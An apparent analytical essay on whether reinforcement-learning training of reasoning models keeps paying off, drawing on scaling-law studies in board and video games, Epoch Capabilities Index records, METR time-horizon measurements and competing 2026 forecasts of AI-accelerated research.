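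GPT-4.5 was a better test because it was larger than most models. If it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, that was half a generation by OpenAI's earlier standard, and the law would predict a loss about 11% lower. A modest improvement was therefore consistent with the old trend. At the time, RL improved models more for the same money, so it could make sense for developers to stop scaling up pre-training for a while even if it had not reached a limit.

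Opinion about pre-training had changed by the end of 2025. In November, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, said that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of it. In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was still seeing gains from pre-training. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI figures that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. The loss of new base models fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as it had before.

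Those figures are plotted against release date, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better recipes. If it came mostly from better recipes, people in 2024 may have been right that larger runs with the existing recipe no longer brought enough improvement to justify the compute. Anyone who thought pre-training could not improve further was wrong.

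### Learning board games from scratch

RL had produced large gains in games long before reasoning models. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random moves and learned by playing against itself. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and then lost no games in a 100-game match against it.

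The gains also slowed. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after three days of training. It reached the level of the next version, AlphaGo Master, after 21 days and exceeded it after 40. An observer could not have told from these times alone whether the method was nearing its limit or still improving steadily on a logarithmic scale of training time.

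In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) answered this question for Hex, a simpler game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method. Hex suits this kind of study because the board can be any size and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

Each run followed a rough S-curve and levelled off at a rating that depended on the network. But the best rating across all runs at each level of compute rose steadily, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. At that rate, a network with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Results from small boards also predicted results on larger ones. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so Jones could forecast the compute a large board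 would need from smaller experiments on small boards.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same straight-line pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, again up to perfect play. Their slope was about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, less than half of Jones's, and they could not explain the difference. The slope therefore varied even among simple board games trained with the same algorithm.

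They also worked out the best network size for each amount of compute. When they extended that trend to the compute DeepMind had used, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than the recommended size. This suggests that DeepMind's method may have been able to improve further than its training curves showed. The suggestion is loose, because it extrapolates from tiny networks and simple games across many orders of magnitude.

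The trend can also reverse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and the African board game Oware, playing strength rose with network size and then fell as networks grew larger still. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline didn't begin because there was no room left to improve. The likely cause was the mix of positions in the training games. Many different games of Oware end in the same few positions, so those positions appear very often in training. The largest networks became better at those endings and worse at the opening, which matters more. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted continued gains.

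### Training against search

AlphaZero's method uses compute at two stages, as reasoning models do. The network learns during training, and during a game the program searches through possible continuations before each move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later showed that a formula allowing for several bends could accurately extend Jones's curves for the effect of extra search.

Jones found that ten times as much training let a Hex-playing network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that ten times as much RL improved o1 only about as much as using three times as many tokens. RL therefore replaced much more inference compute in Hex than in o1.

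Jones's result is also one of the two behind Ord's millionfold estimate. On Jones's figure alone, a hundredfold increase in training compute has the same effect as using 15 × 15, or 225, times as much inference, rather than the 1,000 times Ord assumed. Using 225 in Ord's calculation lowers the required increase in RL compute from a millionfold to about 50,000-fold, though there is no strong reason to prefer either number for language models.

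### Video games

Wins against an opponent give a smooth measure of skill, but scores in most other tasks don't. In the video game StarPilot, for example, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20, so a plot of score against compute bends because of how the game awards points.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, avoided this problem by measuring skill in compute. They defined a network's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute that any network of the same type needs to reach the same score. If a score of 15 requires at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, every network that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. With this measure, networks of different sizes followed a power law much like the one for language models, in both StarPilot and a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a complex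 battle game.

The measure can estimate how efficiently an untried network would reach a score that has already been achieved, but it can't predict scores above the best so far, which is a serious drawback for forecasting. Because the measure is defined to put the best result at each level of compute on a straight line, that line isn't evidence of steady returns.

For CoinRun, a game that a network either wins or loses, Hilton and colleagues did find a measure that can be extrapolated. The ratio of failures to successes fell by about 60% with each tenfold increase in compute. A network that wins 80% of its games would win about 91% with ten times as much compute, and 96% with a hundred times as much. The success rate follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, the same type of curve that Khatri and colleagues later used for language models.

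Hilton and colleagues also tested whether delayed rewards flatten the curve. They used a toy task, labelling handwritten digits, and varied how many past actions the algorithm credited for each reward. Once that number was large, doubling it roughly doubled the practice needed. Their results suggest that longer delays mostly shift the curve to the right without changing its slope.

This result slightly eases Ord's concern that long tasks provide too little information. Longer tasks would take more compute to reach each level of skill, but a developer who kept task length fixed could still expect the same gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The curve would be flatter if the developer lengthened tasks while adding compute. The experiment also left out the hardest part of long tasks, finding a successful approach.

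### What changes when RL starts from a language model

AlphaZero's training curve covers everything it learned, starting from random moves, whereas a reasoning model's RL curve begins after pre-training has taught it language, mathematics and code. The early gains can come very quickly because the model solves some problems from the start. Hilton and colleagues estimated that their networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much practice at Dota 2 as a person, and expected pre-trained networks to need less. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* showed that the later gains depend on the base model, so the slope for a model trained from scratch predicts them poorly.

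Self-play also keeps games evenly matched, because the opponent improves at the same rate, and the rules determine the winner without error. Language models have no equivalent for most kinds of work. Tasks become too easy and graders make mistakes, so developers of reasoning models have to buy or build suitable tasks and graders.

AlphaZero learns from every move as well as from the result of each game. Its search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and training pushes the network towards those moves. In the simplest form of RL for language models, by contrast, a rollout of 10,000 tokens gets a single reward at the end. This difference may be one reason training was worth so much more relative to inference in Hex than in o1.

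In Hex and Connect Four, researchers could compare their networks with perfect play and confirm that a plateau meant the networks had almost nothing left to learn. Programming and research have no perfect standard for comparison, so a plateau there could come from the test, the training recipe, the training tasks or the base model.

### Is RL waiting for its GPT-2 or its GPT-3?

Amodei compares early RL tasks with GPT-1's narrow training text because GPT-2, which was trained on more varied text, began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, performing a crude linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. He says Anthropic also builds RL tasks to get a model that generalises, without trying to cover every skill.

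GPT-2 was trained on broader text than GPT-1, but it was also larger and took far more compute to train, so the comparison doesn't show how much breadth contributed by itself. Varied training data is also more expensive to get for RL, because developers have to make most of the tasks, whereas the text for GPT-2 was already on the web.

A direct test would train models on a growing number of subjects and measure their progress in a field left out of training. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with automatic checks to tasks without them, but the company has not published the data. The public results, such as those of Tan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, are mixed and come from small models.

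Before GPT-3, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for each task. GPT-3 could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect RL to make the same jump once developers train on thousands of varied environments instead of a few. All three work at Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in this being true.

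"The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL" estimates how many tasks it would take to raise R1's RL compute a thousandfold, to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, measuring the tasks by the time a person would need to do them. By its count, R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each is about six years of continuous human work. A thousandfold increase would then take about 6,000 years of tasks, which it rounds up to the nearest order of magnitude, 10,000. It compares this to the effort that went into making a game like Grand Theft Auto V.

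The calculation relies on Erdil's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, which is probably much too high. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step. That is about 333,000 problems, counting repeats, or just over three years of human work. Its RL probably took between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP. Scaling up from these numbers gives roughly 27,000 to 95,000 years, which is several times their estimate but close to the tens of thousands of years of writing that they say went into GPT-3's training text.

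To produce so many tasks, they propose "replication training", in which a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program serves as the grader. The web is full of software, which could supply training tasks for coding much as web text supplied data for pre-training. But they acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering work, and they doubt the method would teach management or open-ended planning.

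This makes the forecast fairly convincing for software and much less so for other work. GPT-3's training text covered nearly every subject people write about, while a supply of programs to copy covers only software. It is also hard to tell whether the jump has already happened, because developers rarely disclose which environments they trained on. An agent that handles unfamiliar software well may have learned to generalise, or it may have practised on something very similar.

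### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever was much less optimistic in his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas on a small scale, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when pre-training gave companies a low-risk way to turn money into better models. Now that text was running short and models were already huge, he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

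He hesitated to call the growth of RL "scaling". Long rollouts use a lot of compute and teach the model relatively little, so he thinks developers should ask whether they could use the compute more productively. He expects critics, which he calls value functions, to make RL more efficient, but he thinks RL could learn the same things more slowly without them.

His deeper concern is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing RL tasks to resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on.

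Spending by AI companies did not slow, which is some evidence that the age of scaling did not end in 2025. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and that OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, and companies can spend heavily on a method whose returns are falling.

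Sutskever's claim about research has held up better. It fits the account of McCandlish, who credits better algorithms with much of Anthropic's recent progress. New ideas still require large budgets, though, because developers need a lot of compute to test them. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues had to train more than 400 models to correct the pre-training recipe.

This history also counts against a strong version of Amodei's view. He told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics such as compute, the amount and breadth of data, and a goal that can be scaled up. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but more text, and did much better. The extra text could count as one of Amodei's basics, but researchers had to work carefully to find out how much text a model needed.

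### S-curves in other technologies

Forecasters of other technologies face a similar problem, usually with time on the horizontal axis in place of compute. A common model is the logistic curve:

y(t) = A / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here *A* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *m* is the midpoint, when the technology reaches half that ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later gives nearly the same early values, so *A* is very hard to estimate from early data.

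Suppose a technology has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in year 10 and a *k* of 0.5. A forecaster who believes the ceiling is 200 can fit a curve through the first and latest measurements. The table shows how far that curve misses the measurements in between.

| Latest measurement | Share of true ceiling reached | Largest error of the curve with twice the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 12% | 2% |
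| Year 8 | 27% | 6% |
| Year 10 | 50% | 16% |

In year 6, measurement errors of a few percent would hide the difference between the curves. The wrong curve then predicts a level of 152 in year 14, when the true level is 88. The forecaster has a reasonable chance of noticing the mistake by the midpoint, when half the growth is over.

A forecast for one method may not hold for a whole industry, because a new method can take over as the old one flattens. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and levelled off in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept improving performance by putting several cores on each chip. Jones's Hex networks show the same pattern. Every run flattened, but larger networks took over from smaller ones, and the best results stayed on a straight line over the whole range.

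Straight-line progress across an industry is therefore weak evidence that its current method has room left. The line continues only if someone finds a successor to that method in time. For Jones, the successor was a larger network, which was easy to plan for. A company whose RL has levelled off might be able to use a better base model, which it can also plan for, but it might instead need a new algorithm, and it can't plan when it will find one.

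### A small and related set of cases

Pre-training, board games and video games all showed regular gains over many tenfold increases in compute, as long as researchers kept the other parts of training in balance. Individual runs levelled off long before the method did. Some setbacks, such as the undertrained models before Chinchilla and the large networks that got worse at Oware, came from how people trained the models rather than from a limit of the method. This history gives some reason to doubt early claims that RL training has reached its limit.

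Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. If we treat them as independent successes and start with no opinion about the odds, the chance that the next method also keeps scaling could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 99%.

The cases aren't independent either. They all involve neural networks from the same decade, and some of the same people worked on them. Jones compared training with search at Kaplan's suggestion. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei worked together on the 2020 scaling law and now help run a company that is betting on RL.

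The list also leaves out most of the failures. Researchers rarely scale up a method a thousandfold after it disappoints in small experiments, so methods that flatten early seldom have long scaling curves to study. RL training has already done well in small experiments, which makes the successful cases somewhat more relevant to it. But each of those methods started with a small budget that could grow quickly, and leading developers have already used up most of that room for growth in RL.

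## Has progress slowed as reinforcement learning budgets caught up?

By the end of 2025, leading developers had probably used up most of their room to scale up RL cheaply, so the pace of progress in 2026 is a rough test of how much that scaling had contributed. On the broadest public measure, the best models improved at least as fast in 2026 as in the fifteen months before. It is much harder to say how much of this improvement came from RL, because developers were improving almost everything else about their models at the same time.

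### How large a slowdown to expect

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI thought progress might slow once RL compute reached the scale of the frontier training budget. Late that year, Ord expected further increases in compute to contribute less than earlier ones had. Neither said how large the slowdown would be, but the growth rates allow a rough estimate.

Between o1 and o3, RL compute grew at a pace of tenfold every four months, or three tenfold increases a year. Fourfold growth a year is only 0.6 of a tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase still added the same number of points, RL compute would add a fifth as many points each year as before.

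### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Checking whether progress has slowed requires a measure that covers several years. Most benchmarks don't stay useful that long, because they can't be used to compare the leading models once all of them score close to 100%. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to get around this problem. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them.

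The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and finds the values that best fit all the scores together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* sets how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model Y takes only the hard one and scores 50%. If *a* is 1 for both benchmarks, X's capability is 2.2 above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 1.4 below that of the hard one. Y's capability equals the difficulty of the hard benchmark, so Y is 1.4 ahead of X. The formula predicts Y would score 97% on the easy benchmark. Shared benchmarks like the hard one let Epoch AI compare models that have few tests in common, including models released years apart.

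Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which charts the index, points out that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, which can move older scores by a few points.

### The record since 2023

In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models before reasoning models and another to those since. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The table uses the scores behind those lines, plus the 174 that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

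| Best models at the start and end | Period | Gain in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, without reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 11.4 | 6 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro | September 2024 to December 2025 | 18.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 7.4 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | June to November 2026 | 11.5 | 27 |

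If growth in RL compute had produced all 14 points a year, slowing that growth to a fifth would have cut the gain to about 3 points a year. If it had produced only the 8 points by which reasoning models outpaced the earlier trend, the gain would have fallen to between 7 and 8 points a year. At those rates, the best score would have risen by about 3 or 7 points between December 2025 and November 2026, but it rose by 19.

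The slowdown that Josh You thought possible had not happened by late 2026. RL compute may have grown faster than he assumed, or a given increase in it may have started to produce larger gains. Other advances may also have compensated, as he had said they might. Ord's forecast is harder to check because it concerned compute's contribution to progress, and the index measures only total progress.

The evidence for a steady pace is stronger than the evidence for an acceleration. The last period in the table is only five months long, so an error of 3 points in either score would change its yearly rate by 7 points. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159 to 166. Epoch AI's trend line gave 168 for the week Fable 5.2 was released, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, and the new model's score is at the very top of that interval.

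When the faster pace began is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. For that analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the earlier date is right, something besides the release of reasoning models had already started to speed up progress.

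### METR's task lengths

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has a model try each task six times. It then estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The task length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

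*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the test with a larger one and got almost the same long-run figure, 196 days. Growth has been faster recently. AI Futures Project cut its estimates of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Task length grows by a factor of 3.6 each year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months.

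In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examined how the first large increases in RL had affected this trend. He had thought there was a reasonable case that much more RL could bring models to 8-hour tasks by then. Instead, he found no very large jumps and a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with a historical 210 (Greenblatt, 2025). RL compute was growing faster then than it ever could again. If it really was growing about a thousandfold a year, a roughly 50% faster pace of progress is a modest return.

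Models passed the 8-hour mark about six months later. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

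But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. The paper put o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Growth from 110 minutes to 12 hours in under ten months means a doubling every 109 days. At 66 hours, the doubling time would be 57 days, a dramatic acceleration. At 5.3 hours, it would be 193 days, in line with the old long-run trend.

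The intervals are so wide because the test has few very long tasks, and METR often has to estimate how long those would take a person. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The old test therefore became least informative after RL budgets had caught up, when it was most needed to judge whether progress had slowed.

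Two independent checks of the statistics give more confidence in the trend than in any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%.

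*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easy range between GPT-4 and o1, so the time-horizon chart probably exaggerates their progress in those years. Later growth required larger gains in ability, which makes a hidden slowdown since o1 less likely.

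METR published a new version of the test on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

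### Why steady progress does not prove large returns to RL

A company that releases a better model has usually changed its base model, training algorithm, training tasks and answer length since the last one. It may also run many copies of the model on one problem. The index combines the effects of all these factors into one number.

A clean test would be to train an old and a new base model, each with a small and a large amount of RL, and give the four resulting models the same number of tokens to answer with. Suppose they got the following scores.

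| | Small amount of RL | Ten times as much RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 150 | 154 |
| New base model | 155 | 162 |

The total gain is 12 points. RL adds 4 points on the old base model and 7 on the new one, while the better base model adds 5 points with little RL and 8 with a lot. Three of the 12 points appear only when a developer makes both changes, so even this experiment couldn't fully separate their effects. It would still measure how much the next tenfold increase in RL adds on the current base model. No leading developer has published such a comparison.

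The pre-training loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster in early 2026, shortly before the steepest stretch of the index. If progress did accelerate in 2026, better base models are a likely cause. The loss figures come only from OpenAI, though, while an Anthropic model set the November record, and a better base model probably also increases what RL can add.

### Several releases on one base model

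DeepSeek comes closest to holding the base model fixed. It built four releases on the base model it finished in December 2024, and Epoch AI has scored all of them.

| Release | Long reasoning | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | No | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| R1, January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| V3 update, March 2025 | No | 137.1 | 134.0 to 138.7 |
| R1 update, May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 | 140.0 to 143.4 |

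R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, as much as the best models gain in five or six months. Its update four months later added only 2.3 points, and the intervals for the two R1 versions overlap. This looks like diminishing returns on one base model, but DeepSeek did not publish the update's compute, so the smaller gain could instead reflect a smaller increase in RL compute, with the slope unchanged.

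The V3 update gained 4 points without long reasoning, so better post-training also improved ordinary answers. Of the two updates, the one with long reasoning scored 4.9 points higher. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points higher than the one that answers directly.

These three comparisons suggest that teaching a base model to reason at length added about 5 to 7 points in 2025. The best score rose by 37 points between o1-mini and Fable 5.2. Since o1-mini already reasoned at length, that rise must have come from other improvements to reasoning models, of which additional RL is only one.

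Cursor's test of Composer 1.5 also kept the base model fixed, but not the length of the answers. Ord's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 is still the closest public one at equal length, and it found only a small gain. Both Sonnet models predate most of the growth in RL budgets.

### Extra compute per answer

Some of the rise in the index comes from using more compute per answer. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data are OpenAI Pro models, which use more compute per question than the standard versions. Comparing each Pro model with its standard version shows roughly how much the extra compute adds.

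| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the Pro score rose by 11.4 points and the standard score by 8.7. Nearly a quarter of the Pro gain therefore came from a larger benefit from extra inference. The uncertainty in the individual scores is about as large as these differences, so the steady increase is only suggestive. The standard versions may also use more tokens per answer than they used to, which this comparison doesn't measure.

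Running many agents at once can make the cause of a gain even harder to identify. In an introduction to an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, the economics writer Noah Smith writes that people widely attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. Such a result depends on how good each agent is, how many there are and how well they divide the work. RL may have improved the agents, but we can't tell from the result by how much.

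### What the indices miss

Combining benchmarks only partly solves the problem of saturated tests. In the index's formula, with *a* equal to 1, a model 3 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and a model 5 units above it scores 99%. On a 100-question test, that is a difference of four answers, which a few badly written questions could hide. The best models' index scores therefore depend mostly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them.

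Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying progress has slowed, or that a new model is a big leap, assumes a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature in degrees has this property, but no measure of AI capability does. A better score usually means a better model, but a steady gain of 14 points a year could reflect improvements in ability that are getting larger or smaller.

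This weakens any claim about the exact rate, including the comparison with the 2025 forecasts. But a slowdown could be hidden only if later points on the index represented less improvement than earlier ones, and some evidence suggests that later points still represent a good deal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two randomly assigned models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The models are four months and 7.5 index points apart.

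The pilot covered only one task, which a computer can score automatically by measuring a script's speed. Progress looks much less impressive on work that has no automatic check. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index. Models' strengths also vary across economically important fields. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but reports that it is weak at software engineering.

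Larger gains on checkable work are only weak evidence that RL caused much of the progress. RL is easiest to apply where a program can grade the result, but checkable tasks also tend to be more clearly defined, which would help a model however it was trained. The pattern still suggests that an index built mainly from automatically graded tests overstates gains across the whole range of work.

### The case for faster progress

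The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects progress to speed up sharply, but its forecast timelines have not always been getting shorter. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the group member with the shortest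 forecast gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their strongest evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which fits 2 to the power of 0.8. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

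They then extended the trend in several ways. Most simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

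The best reply is that the evidence from Anthropic is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. METR would not be surprised by an overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which by the same arithmetic would put the speed-up from AI at about 1.2 to 2.4 times. At the low end, there would be much less reason to shorten the forecasts.

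Even if the central estimate is right, it is weak evidence about how much models gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. AI that writes code and runs experiments can help researchers find better algorithms, improve pre-training or build more training tasks. Progress could speed up for those reasons even if each tenfold increase adds no more than before.

### The case for diminishing returns

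Naam doubts that AI research is about to take off. In a September post, summarised in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he pointed out that token use per researcher at OpenAI had risen 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. That is about 25% more experiments for each tenfold increase in tokens. He tentatively estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

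His October essay makes a similar argument about teams of agents. More agents can solve many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as the number of agents grows. Smith replied in his introduction that this may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving so steadily and quickly. The number of experiments is also an incomplete measure of research, since chip supply limits how many a company can run and AI might help researchers choose better ones.

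Naam's strongest evidence came in November, from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from the index that the best model of early September should have had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. That horizon is 133 times the one implied by OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he matches the estimates to the models the companies were using, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

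Naam himself lists several objections. The index may be a poor way to estimate task lengths, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a lot. If a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 75% of the time and could never have an 80% horizon. The internal figures would then barely change, even if models improved greatly on the tasks that can be done.

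The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an assessment of Anthropic, and Naam on data from OpenAI and Google, so both could be describing their evidence correctly. Naam has urged Anthropic to publish the same kind of internal data as the other two, which would show whether its models complete much longer tasks in everyday research.
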